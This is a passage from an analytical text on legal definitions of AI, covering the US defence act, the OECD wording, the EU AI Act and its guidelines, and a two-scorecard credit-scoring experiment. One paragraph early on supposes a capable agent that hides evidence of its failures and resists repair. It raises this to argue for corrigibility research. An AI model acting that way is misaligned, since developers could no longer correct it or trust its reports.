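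Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, disputes this history. She told Albergotti that academics and company safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that the British government's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. Both accounts may be accurate for different groups of people, but neither shows which use of the word is best now.

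Surveys of opinion don't settle the question either. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and concludes that existential threat is not their main concern. That is a reason not to call extinction the whole field's priority, but most of those researchers may never have studied existential risk, and a risk can be serious even if few people work on it.

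Kasirzadeh answers the charge of dilution by comparing AI safety with other kinds of engineering. Aircraft inspections developed over decades as investigators learned from crashes, and AI safety could likewise begin with failures that people can observe now. Visible benefits would also help justify work on longer-term risks. She accepts extinction as a legitimate subject and objects only to treating it as the sole or most urgent reason for AI policy.

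The comparison with aircraft works well for the scorecard and the image classifier, whose failures people can study and correct. Unlike an aircraft, however, a capable agent with a bad goal might hide evidence of its failures and resist repair. Research on present failures could still help to detect such an agent, for example by improving methods of interpreting networks. But it can't replace work on corrigibility, because developers may not get a second attempt if a system resists correction.

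## How legislators combined the two kinds of definition

Legislators in the United States and Europe have avoided choosing between agent-based and technique-based definitions of AI, and their main definitions contain parts of both. Safety researchers can work for years without settling whether AI has to be an agent, but a company about to sell a product in a regulated market needs an answer sooner, because it may determine whether the company has legal duties.

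### Five definitions in one American statute

The US Congress simply put the rival definitions side by side. Section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019 names five kinds of artificial intelligence, and anything that matches one of them counts:

1. a system that copes with changing and unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", or one that gets better by learning from data;
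2. a system for tasks that call for humanlike abilities, such as perceiving, planning, communicating or acting physically;
3. a system "designed to think or act like a human", including neural networks;
4. "a set of techniques, including machine learning", for approximating a cognitive task;
5. a system "designed to act rationally", including a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning and acting.

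Items 3 and 5 cover three of the four combinations in Russell and Norvig's scheme. Item 4 is technique-based and falls outside that scheme. It also differs from the other items because it describes a set of techniques, not a system, and a set of techniques can't have duties attached to it. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* labels the whole definition a "lineage definition", and later federal laws refer to it.

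Listing alternatives broadens a definition, because each one covers systems that the others exclude. The thermostat seems to satisfy item 1, since it handles varying and unpredictable weather without supervision. When Stanford Law School first tried to match the five items to a graded taxonomy of AI, it assigned item 1 to three different levels.

The definition's breadth did little harm at first. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) points out that the definition applies only for the purposes of section 238, which concerned the Defense Department's own work on AI. The same act required the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by 13 August 2019, but Aftergood (2019) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS* that this did not happen.

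Congress then adopted a second definition for its national AI programme. In the U.S. Code (2020), AI is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The U.S. Code (2024) keeps this wording, so federal law now has two definitions, only one of which names techniques.

### The OECD's agent and environment

The second American definition follows the one that the OECD adopted in 2019. The OECD based its wording on a simple model in which sensors collect data from an environment, an "operational logic" selects actions based on the objectives, and actuators change the environment. This model resembles Legg and Hutter's loop of perceptions and actions but has no reward or score. A system that pursues its objectives badly still qualifies, including a self-driving car that overlooks pedestrians, which a safety regulator would want to cover.

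Without a score, however, nothing in the model keeps out the thermostat, which has a sensor, a rule and a switch.

OECD member countries approved a revised definition in November 2023 (OECD, 2024). It replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", which made room for systems whose objectives nobody wrote down, such as a chatbot that learned from examples to answer politely. The revision also added "content" to the outputs, making clear that the definition covered text and pictures. Finally, it introduced the verb "infers", so an AI system is now one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

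The OECD still names no techniques in the new definition, but when it explains what the term usually covers, it lists some, including machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, along with application areas such as computer vision and speech recognition. A reader who can't tell from the definition whether a program infers will probably turn to that list.

### The technique list in the EU's first draft

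The European Commission began from the other end. Its proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, required a system to pass two tests. Developers had to have used a technique listed in Annex I, and the software had to be able to generate outputs, for objectives that people had defined, that influence its surroundings. Annex I had three headings:

- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems;
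- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation.

Since nearly all useful software produces some output that influences something, the annex largely determined which software the definition covered. Its third heading covered the ice-cream seller's sales forecast and a great deal of other ordinary software.

In comments circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Denmark objected that the definition covered "common statistical systems" that had been around for decades. It wanted to add that an AI system "operates with a level of autonomy", which it considered the key difference from traditional software. It also wanted an explanatory passage to exclude codified rules, meaning software that automates rule-based actions with defined inputs and outputs. It feared that people would otherwise mistake every automated decision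 for AI.

Denmark also objected to letting the Commission update the list in Annex I by itself, which the proposal allowed through a delegated act. The EU's treaties allow such acts to change only the "non-essential" parts of a law, and Denmark asked the Council's lawyers whether the definition of AI was one of those. It seems hard to call the definition non-essential, since everything else in the law depends on it. Revising the list might therefore have required the full legislature. That is a difficulty for defenders of technique lists, who usually answer the charge that lists go out of date by saying that they can be revised.

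*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* recounts that the Council, where the member governments negotiate, then reached a compromise that replaced the annex with two recitals. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding by themselves. These two described machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The compromise removed the statistical heading, but logistic regression, one of the most common statistical methods, was still named as an example of machine learning.

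The final Act, published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, has no annex listing techniques that count as AI. Its definition, in Article 3(1), largely follows the OECD's 2023 text. Recital 12, which explains the definition, doesn't mention regression.

| | OECD, 2019 | Commission's proposal, 2021 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Machine-based system | Software built with a listed technique | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
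| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Must it infer? | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Is "content" among the outputs? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Varying levels | Not mentioned | Varying levels | Varying levels |
| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Varies | Optional |

Denmark had asked for the definition to include autonomy and exclude codified rules. The final law contains both provisions, but neither turned out to be as clear as Denmark had hoped.

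### Seven elements, six of which fit a thermostat

The Act requires the European Commission to explain how to apply the definition. The Commission published a first version of its guidelines in February 2025. *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) describes that version as non-binding and open to revision. The final text, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), is dated 29 July. It divides Article 3(1) into seven elements, which do not all have to be present during both development and use. An electronic version of the thermostat meets six of the seven.

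| Element | How the Commission reads it | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software of any kind | Yes |
| Autonomy | Has some independence from human control | Yes, it switches the heating by itself |
| Adaptiveness | May learn while in use, but need not | Not required |
| Objectives | Has stated goals, or goals deducible from behaviour | Yes, a room near 20 °C |
| Inference | Works out how to generate its outputs | In dispute |
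| Outputs | Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes, on or off |
| Influence | Affects a physical or virtual environment | Yes, it warms the room |

The legislators' autonomy requirement excludes only machines that people operate by hand throughout, although it was supposed to separate AI from other systems. Under the guidelines, a system is autonomous enough if a person types in the inputs and the system then generates an output that nobody specified exactly, as a pocket calculator does. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* observes that this is closer to plain automation than to autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, which depends on a system's own learning. Russell and Norvig's sense would also have excluded the thermostat and perhaps the expert system.

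The requirement that a system have objectives is no more selective, since anyone can deduce a goal from the behaviour of almost anything. The same paper therefore agrees with the legal scholar Philipp Hacker that ordinary software can meet every part of the definition except inference. The European Commission likewise calls the ability to infer a "key, indispensable condition" that distinguishes AI systems from other systems.

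### How recital 12 brings the techniques back

The word "infer" is ambiguous in recital 12. It can mean obtaining outputs from inputs, which happens mostly while a system is in use, or deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which happens mostly while developers build the system.

The first meaning excludes almost nothing. Under ISO/IEC 22989, a fact and a rule are enough to make an inference. For the thermostat, the fact is that the room is at 19.5 °C, the rule is to turn the heating on at that temperature, and the inference is the correct decision to turn it on. The European Commission maintains that its own reading doesn't contradict the standard.

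The second meaning excludes too much. It covers the chatbot, whose developers obtained billions of numbers by training on text, but not the medical expert system, whose rules came from interviews with specialists rather than from a machine's analysis of data. The guidelines tie the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to the building phase, yet they count early medical expert systems as AI.

The expert system qualifies because recital 12 lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches, alongside machine learning, among the techniques that make inference possible. In machine learning, a system works out from data how to reach its objectives. Logic- and knowledge-based approaches infer from encoded knowledge or from a symbolic representation of the task. These are the first two headings of the old Annex I, with brief explanations. Article 3(1) reads like an agent-based definition, with objectives,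 inputs, outputs and an environment, but to apply its one selective condition, inference, people have to ask how the system was built.

Moving the list of techniques from an annex to a recital made it open-ended. A technique missing from Annex I didn't count until the Commission added it. The recital lists only what the techniques "include", so a court can extend it to methods invented later without waiting for an amendment, though this makes it less certain where the list ends.

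Recital 12 also states that the definition should not cover "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches", or systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The second exclusion answers Denmark's worry about codified rules, but it also describes expert systems, since people define all their rules. One possible distinction is that an expert system chains its rules together and may reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down in advance, whereas other software only carries out steps. That seems the most sensible reading, but it depends on how the program uses its rules rather than on who wrote them.

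### Where the guidelines conflict

The guidelines were meant to settle such cases, but in several places, systems that count as AI under one numbered paragraph appear not to count under another.

| Subject | Treated as AI, or as an AI technique | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Search and optimisation methods (39) | A chess program that uses minimax (48) |
| Expert systems | Early systems for medical diagnosis (39) | "Certain non-AI medical device expert systems" (55) |
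| Sorting | Sorting, searching and matching as ways to reason from encoded knowledge (39) | Databases that sort or filter records (46) |
| Inference | The condition that separates AI from other systems (26) | Systems that can infer but only process data in a basic way (42) |
| Machine learning | Systems that learn from labelled examples (33) | Systems that a basic statistical rule could match (49) |

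The two paragraphs about sorting can be reconciled more easily than some of the others, because a database that finds last month's customers contains records rather than expert knowledge. The European Commission uses the word "certain" in paragraph 55, so some medical expert systems could count as AI and others not, but it never explains which.

Search is a harder case. Paragraph 48 puts the chess program under "classical heuristics", experience-based methods for finding good enough answers quickly, because the program can judge positions without having learned from data and because such methods may adapt and generalise less well than systems that learn. Both reasons also apply to the medical expert system, which paragraph 39 calls a prominent example of AI. Paragraph 39 introduces the logic-based family as one that works "instead of learning from data". Adaptiveness can't be the difference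 either, because paragraph 23 makes it optional.

Annex I had put search and optimisation under its third, statistical heading. When that heading disappeared, paragraph 39 kept search as an AI technique by moving it into the logic-based family. Paragraph 48, however, reads as though the writers had dropped search from the AI techniques.

Paragraph 42 of the guidelines is worse drafted, because it conflicts with both recital 12 and the guidelines' own paragraph 46. It excludes systems that people use to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", on the ground that these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* points out that recital 12 treats the capacity to infer as itself going beyond basic data processing. Under the recital,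 then, a system that can infer cannot be limited to basic data processing. Paragraph 46 reserves "basic data processing" for fixed human-programmed rules without machine learning, yet paragraph 42 gives machine learning models as examples.

The mention of regression is also puzzling, according to the paper. Fitting a regression is an optimisation, since the computer looks for the weights with the smallest error, but so is training a neural network. And a regression model doesn't normally speed up or approximate an optimisation method. Two readings are possible, and the choice between them matters a good deal in credit scoring. The Commission may have meant to exclude all systems based on regression. Alternatively, paragraph 42 may concern only tools for faster computation, and fitting weights to data may already meet recital 12's condition of deriving a model from data.

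The examples that follow support the narrower conclusion. One is a physics simulation in which a trained model estimates cloud processes or turbulence to speed up a forecast. Another is a satellite network that predicts traffic to allocate bandwidth. In each, the learned part reduces the computation needed for an existing calculation. But paragraph 42 also suggests that long, established use is a sign that a system doesn't go beyond basic processing. That comes close to writing the AI effect into the guidance, since a method would stop counting as AI once people were used to it.

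Paragraph 49 applies a different test, based on how a system performs. It excludes every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even though such systems may technically rely on machine learning. The examples are all very simple: predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, a share price from its historical average, or a shop's daily sales from the mean. Annex I would have covered the ice-cream seller, but paragraph 49 presumably does not.

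Taken literally, though, the rule has odd results. Suppose a company trains a neural network to predict how many days a complaint will take to resolve. The network is off by 2.9 days on average, and guessing the mean of past cases is off by 3.0. Guessing the mean is almost as accurate, so the network is probably not AI. If the company then retrains it on better data and the error falls to 1.5 days, it becomes AI, although the technique is the same. The company has to build the simpler method and compare the two to find out its legal position.

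A system that performs badly can be excluded in the same way. On this reading, paragraph 49 leaves out a network that ranks job applicants no better than a crude formula, because a basic rule can achieve the same performance. The applicants it wrongly rejects lose as much as those wrongly rejected by a better system. Schuett criticised achievement-based definitions for leaving out the self-driving car that fails to see pedestrians, and paragraph 49 introduces that fault into a definition that had otherwise avoided it. A regulator probably would, and should, confine the paragraph to systems like those in its examples.

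The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no complete list of covered systems is possible. That is fair for borderline cases, but minimax chess and medical expert systems are textbook examples of AI, both about fifty years old or older. Because the guidance has no consistent reason for separating them, it is unlikely to help much with newer software.

### Does it matter, if most AI systems have no duties?

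The definition is broad, but the European Commission states at the end of its guidelines that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. The Act's prohibitions, rules for high-risk systems and transparency rules apply only to particular practices and uses. Whether a chess program on a phone counts as AI makes no practical difference to its owner, because the program doesn't affect anyone's rights.

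This answer to over-inclusion is mostly right, and it resembles the condition on use that makes broad lists of techniques workable. It isn't fully accurate, though, because Article 4 of the Act required everyone who provides or professionally uses an AI system of any risk level to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Legislators softened that duty in 2026, but a firm must still take some measures to support its staff's knowledge if a system it uses counts as AI.

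The reply also does not address under-inclusion. The special rules for high-risk uses apply only to systems that meet the definition. Systems that set priorities for sending out ambulances are on the Act's high-risk list. One such system might look several moves ahead, as a chess program does, and score each arrangement of ambulances with a formula that its programmers wrote. If paragraph 39 governs, its maker has to manage risks, keep technical documentation and provide for human oversight. The maker has none of those duties if paragraph 48 governs, even though patients depend on the program just as much.

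The Act's prohibitions raise the same issue. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems intended to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Software for painting the same image by hand is not an AI system, so only other laws can apply to it. The distinction makes some sense here, because the new danger is how little effort the automated version takes.

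### What the 2026 amendments and the courts have changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It rewrote Article 3's definition of "safety component" and added two definitions for sizes of company, but did not change Article 3(1).

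The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, but legislators delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and ambulance dispatch until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, found that only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

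The delay also extends the exemption for high-risk systems already in use when the rules start. These systems have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though those for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The guidelines give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026, which is now more than a year too early.

The amending law also brought back a list of techniques, in a new Annex XIV. The list has codes for symbolic AI and expert systems, for machine learning on several kinds of data, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies, including "Agentic AI". An outside body has to inspect some high-risk systems before they can go on sale, and the codes show which kinds of system each body is competent to inspect. Sorting by technique is sensible here because an inspector who understands rule-based software may know little about image recognition. The Commission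 may update the list by itself, but this should not be a concern because the list doesn't determine what the Act covers.

One code, however, includes "AI systems based on search and optimisation". This implies that some search programs are AI, though not that all are, and unlike the guidelines, the code is part of the law. It makes the stated reasons for excluding the chess program look even weaker.

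Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it does not appear to have ruled on Article 3(1) by early December 2026. A prominent AI case before it concerns copyright. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advises the Court on whether Google's Gemini chatbot may reuse press articles in its answers, based on the EU's copyright directives and Hungarian law. Nobody disputes that Gemini is AI. A useful ruling on the definition will probably have to wait until a company whose product is less clearly AI disputes that the Act covers it, to avoid an expensive duty.

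### Four test systems under Article 3(1)

Until then, the likely results for the thermostat, the chess program, the medical expert system and the chatbot are as follows.

| System | Recital 12 | Commission's guidelines | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One rule, written by a person | Basic data processing | Not AI |
| Chess program | Fits both the logic-based techniques and the exclusion | Named among the exclusions, though its method is an AI technique | Probably not AI |
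| Medical expert system | Infers from encoded knowledge | Named as AI | AI |
| Chatbot | Learned from data | Language models named as an example | AI |

An ordinary thermostat falls outside the definition, but some thermostats learn when a household gets up and comes home. If such a thermostat averages the past week's times, paragraph 49 excludes it as a simple predictor. If it instead trains a small neural network that predicts those times much better than the average does, it is an AI system, though hardly any duties apply to it.

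A court could easily disagree with the Commission about the chess program. The program holds a symbolic representation of the board and the rules, and uses it to work out a move that no programmer chose. This fits recital 12's description of a logic-based approach well. In the Commission's favor, people wrote both the search procedure and the scoring formula, and neither was derived from data.

The medical expert system is AI under the guidelines, and its maker would probably also have to treat it as a medical device, which would bring in the high-risk rules from August 2028. Article 10 sets quality standards for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, but only the standards for testing data apply to a system that nobody trained. The way a system is built therefore also affects its maker's duties, which can differ somewhat between two systems with the same medical purpose.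 This is reasonable because a system without training data doesn't need standards for it, although the specialists' rules may contain the same prejudices that a regulator would look for in a dataset.

Programs with few rules are also hard to classify. The expert system has several hundred rules and the thermostat has one. The program that suspects meningitis and calls an ambulance has three, and it chains them. Paragraph 39 lists chaining among the operations by which a system reasons, so three rules may be enough, but a court might well hesitate to call such a small program artificial intelligence.

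The chatbot qualifies on any reading because its developers derived its parameters from data, and because the guidelines describe language models that learn to predict the next fragment of a sentence. The provider's duties depend on how the chatbot is used. A general chatbot mainly has to meet transparency rules, while one sold for ranking job applicants has to meet the high-risk rules from December 2027. The language model inside the chatbot comes under a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, and the Commission's guidelines do not address the difference between such a model and an AI system.

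## Two similar credit scorecards, only one of them clearly AI

The credit scorecard is the hardest of the five test systems to classify under the EU's AI Act. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so a scorecard's maker will have to meet the high-risk rules from December 2027 if the scorecard is AI, but not otherwise.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains why credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses. A score often determines whether someone can get a loan, a home, electricity or a phone contract, and it may discriminate. Scoring people only for luxuries, such as premium credit cards or travel loans, doesn't count as high-risk.

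But many scorecards rely on logistic regression, and it is unclear whether that counts as AI. According to the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), lenders' scores come predominantly from traditional statistics, including logistic regression and decision trees. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that disagreement between Commission departments over logistic regression in credit scoring had delayed the guidelines on the definition of AI. In November 2025, after the guidelines were published, *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter article from the European Central Bank's supervisors, still found no clarity on the question.

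### A scale from fixed rules to learned features

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, a June 2026 paper from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, proposes a scale for such cases. The scale grades systems by how much the data, rather than the developers, shaped the way inputs become outputs.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
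|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people fix the whole rule | A hand-written rule that refuses anyone with two missed payments |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Logistic regression on a fixed set of facts |
| 2 | Which of several ready-made options to use | A search that picks the facts to put into the regression |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | A decision tree, which builds its own series of questions |
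| 4 | The features that the rule works with | A deep neural network |

Level 3 has two parts. At 3a, people can read the resulting structure, as they can with a decision tree. At 3b, the structure stays implicit, as in a program that judges each applicant by comparing them with the most similar past borrowers.

To see the difference between levels 1 and 3, suppose a statistician chooses the formula ax² + bx + c to relate risk to income. The data can set a, b and c, which moves and stretches the curve but can never turn it into a staircase. A decision tree produces a staircase, and the data determine how many steps it has and where they are.

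The thermostat is at level 0 and the chatbot at level 4. The scale doesn't apply to the medical expert system or the chess program, because it covers only systems that learn from data. This is a serious gap, because hand-written rules are at level 0, which the Fraunhofer researchers regard as certainly not AI, yet the Commission's guidelines count early medical expert systems as AI. The scale can therefore help to interpret the part of the Act's definition about machine learning, but not the part about logic and encoded knowledge.

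### Building one card by machine and one by hand

The Fraunhofer researchers then built two scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. It contains ten facts about each borrower, such as monthly income and past late payments, and shows whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. The researchers dropped age and number of dependents for ethical reasons. They used 70% of the records to build the scorecards and the other 30% to test them.

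A scorecard can't list separate points for every possible income, so its makers first divide incomes into ranges, a step called binning. On both cards, every range had to contain at least 5% of the borrowers, and risk had to rise or fall steadily from one range to the next, with a few exceptions for missing or zero values.

For the automated card, a decision tree chose the cut-offs. It looked for the split that most reduced entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share p of a group defaulted, the group's entropy is

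H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when half the group defaulted and 0 when everyone or nobody did. Suppose four of eight borrowers defaulted, and the tree could split them at either of two income levels.

| Cut-off | Defaults below | Defaults above | Average entropy after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.81 |
| 5,000 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0.69 |

The tree splits at 5,000, then looks for further splits within each group until it reaches one of its limits.

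People chose the cut-offs for the other card. They started with equal-sized groups, studied the default rate in each, and moved the boundaries by trial and error to separate good borrowers from bad ones more sharply. They left out any fact whose ranges they could not explain intuitively.

The choice of facts also differed. For the automated card, a program repeatedly added whichever fact most improved the card's accuracy, and stopped when the best remaining fact helped too little. For the hand-built card, the researchers kept every fact whose "information value", a measure of how well its ranges separate defaulters from other borrowers, was at least 0.02. Each card has six facts, and five are the same. The sixth is the ratio of debts and living costs to income on the automated card, and the number of property loans on the hand-built one.

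The remaining steps were the same for both. The researchers gave each range a weight equal to the natural logarithm of its share of all good borrowers divided by its share of all defaulters. In an early version of the income ranges, people earning at least 9,900 a month made up 13.7% of good borrowers and 8.7% of defaulters, so that range's weight was ln(13.7/8.7), or about 0.45. Logistic regression then determined how much each fact should count towards the estimated odds of repayment. Finally, the researchers converted the results into points, with every 20 points doubling those odds.

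### Nearly equal accuracy, but not equal scores

The paper reports two measures of accuracy on the test records. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a card gives a randomly chosen defaulter a worse score than a randomly chosen good borrower. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect card scores 1. The automated card reached 0.8517 and the hand-built card 0.8502, so the automated card would rank about 15 more of every 10,000 such pairs correctly.

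Average precision is more informative when defaults are rare. Calculating it means ranking borrowers from riskiest to safest, finding the share of defaulters in the list down to and including each defaulter, and averaging those shares. If the first and third of four borrowers defaulted, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. The automated card scored 0.3737 and the hand-built card 0.3602. A random order would score about 0.067, the share of borrowers who defaulted. The automated card was slightly better on both measures, but a lender would hardly notice the difference.

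The cards themselves are also similar in places.

| Fact about the applicant | Automated card | Hand-built card |
|---|---|---|
| Never 30–59 days late with a payment | 8 | 8 |
| Late once | −13 | −14 |
| Late twice or more | −28 | −29 |
| Monthly income of 3,200 | −5 | −2 |
| Monthly income of 9,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Uses 20% of available credit | 13 | 16 |
| Uses 55% of available credit | −12 | 0 |

The tree and the people chose the same ranges for late payments, since there are few ways to divide small whole numbers. The tree made more ranges than the people did for income (eight versus five) and for the use of credit (ten versus five).

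Two scorecards with similar overall accuracy can still treat the same applicant differently. Consider someone who has never paid late, earns 6,000 a month, uses 20% of the available credit, has one mortgage and spends 30% of income on debts and living costs. This person scores 34 points on the automated card and 36 on the hand-built one. If the same person uses 55% of the available credit, the totals fall to 9 and 20. That 11-point gap changes the estimated odds of repayment by nearly half, and a bank with a cut-off between the two totals would grant the loan using the hand-built card but refuse it using the automated one. The paper doesn't report how many borrowers receive such different totals.

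The experiment also used only one dataset, one split into training and test records, and two cards. Real lenders often start with hundreds of possible facts, which gives an automated search far more chances to find patterns that people would miss. The Fraunhofer researchers say the small dataset doesn't limit their analysis. They are right about the levels, which depend on how people built the cards, but the two methods might differ more in accuracy at a large bank.

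### How the guidelines treat the pair

The Fraunhofer researchers grade each step and give the whole system the level of its highest step.

| Step | Automated card | Hand-built card |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ranges | 3a | 0 |
| Choosing the facts and fitting the regression | 2 | 1 |
| **Whole system** | **3a** | **1** |

Anyone who examined only the finished regression would put both cards at level 1. The tree that chose the ranges matters because those ranges became part of a system that produces a score or decision. The tree produces neither, so it is not an AI system by itself.

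Whether the hand-built card is AI depends on which reading of paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines is right. If the paragraph excludes all regression models, the capability to infer must start above level 1, so the Act covers the automated card but not the hand-built one. It remains uncertain whether the Act covers systems at level 2. If the paragraph excludes only tools for faster computation, the capability can start at level 1, and both cards are AI.

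Lenders prefer the reading that excludes regression. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, says that it and other financial groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower definition. It argues that regression models are deterministic, easy to interpret and unchanging once in use. But a neural network with fixed weights can also be deterministic and unchanging. Singh and colleagues found that none of the 13 banks in their sample let its AI models keep learning after deployment, and the Act doesn't require a system to adapt. Ease of interpretation is an advantage, but it isn't part of the definition.

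*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), defends the broader reading. It relies on paragraph 45 of the guidelines, which distinguishes improving a system's computational performance from adjusting its "decision making models". In ICCL's view, a regression that helps decide who gets a benefit or a loan is covered because it is part of the decision itself. ICCL also points out that recital 12 of the Act describes inference as enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and that any one of these is enough. The broader reading fits the Act better, but only a court can settle the matter.

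### A way out of the Act

If the narrower reading is adopted, a lender could avoid the high-risk rules by having staff choose the ranges and the facts. In the experiment, this reduced AUROC by 0.0015, a loss that may cost the lender much less than complying. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's analysis, predicted that excluding regression could exempt many otherwise high-risk systems from the Act, though it warned that authorities and courts might not follow the guidelines.

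*The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025), by the consultancy Advisense, says that pure logistic regression with manually selected variables and fixed coefficients "likely" falls outside the Act's definition of AI. It treats models with automatic variable selection separately. A bank might follow this advice for innocent reasons, because hand-built scorecards are an old and accepted method. But a bank might also switch to one to stay outside the Act's scope. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) would count that as "avoision", its term for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion of the Act. Staying out of scope is one of the three groups of avoision strategies it describes.

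Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer, and authorities will assess a system split into several parts as a whole. But these safeguards against evasion apply only to AI systems, so they don't cover a product that never counts as AI because of human work during its construction. A bank might therefore escape the rules by having an employee choose the automated card's income ranges, even though it would gain nothing by having the same employee check the card's scores.

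It is also unclear how much human work is needed. On the automated card, two neighbouring income ranges both earn −3 points, so an expert would probably merge them. The Fraunhofer researchers say merging them would leave the card at level 3a, but replacing all the tree's cut-offs with ones chosen by people would remove that level of inference. Most real projects probably fall between these two cases.

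The distinction is weaker still because the people who built the second card also followed the data. They moved the boundaries to increase the information value, and they used a numerical threshold to choose which facts to include, a step a programmer could write in one line of code. An employee who did the tree's calculations on paper might produce exactly the same ranges, so it would be strange if the applicant's protection depended on whether a person or a program did them.

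Applicants may need that protection even when the model is simple. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression that excluded sensitive characteristics still had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised group, meaning the group's rate of favourable outcomes was about two-thirds of the comparison group's. Corrections such as giving some past applications more weight in training raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUROC by only about 0.011. A duty to check for such problems could therefore help applicants without much loss of accuracy, but the Act would not impose that duty on a lender whose regression falls outside it.

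Other EU law would still apply to the hand-built card. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever credit scoring involves automated data processing. Both cards meet that test if software adds up the points, regardless of how their makers chose the ranges. Like Colorado's law on automated decisions, the directive therefore gives lenders no reason to rebuild a scorecard by hand.

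### Why construction may still matter

Defenders of the distinction can reply that two systems with the same accuracy may need different checks. Somebody chose every cut-off on the hand-built card and should be able to justify it, whereas the tree set the end of the automated card's lowest income range at 3,332.5. That figure may reflect a real change in risk or just a quirk of the training records. An inspector should therefore ask whether the automated card's cut-offs stay roughly the same when the lender rebuilds it from different records.

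Automated selection can also bring in facts that a person would have questioned. The debt ratio on the automated card includes alimony payments, so it may lower the scores of some divorced applicants. Counting alimony may be reasonable, since it leaves less money for repayments, but someone should consider this before the card is used. With hundreds of possible facts, such problems would be harder to spot.

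Alcarva's results also suggest that more flexible methods can increase the risk. A neural network predicted defaults better than the regression, with an AUROC of 0.792 against 0.734, but its disparate-impact ratio was worse, at 0.58. However, this comparison does not show how two regressions with different ranges would differ.

These are good reasons to require extra tests of an automated card, but not to exempt the hand-built one. The people who choose its ranges can be prejudiced or make mistakes, and the regression can reproduce unfair patterns in old loan records however the ranges were chosen. For credit scoring, it makes more sense to decide whether the rules apply based on a card's effect on applicants, and to decide which checks the lender must do based on how the card was built.

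## Drawing a line around the most dangerous models

Laws on extreme risk need a definition that includes the most capable chatbots but leaves out credit scorecards, which can treat people unfairly but can't help anyone build a weapon. A list of techniques is little help because the two use closely related methods. Universal intelligence would separate them in principle, but nobody can calculate Υ, and the formula doesn't include a threshold. Companies also need to know whether a law will apply before they spend heavily on training, and officials need a way to check.

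Most legislators have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP). A guide to New York's law, published on the legal news site Mondaq, wrongly gives the unit as operations "per second", which is a measure of speed. The American export controls of the 1990s did use a computer's speed, but the new laws use the total for one model, however long training took.

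### A presumption in Europe, a fixed line in America

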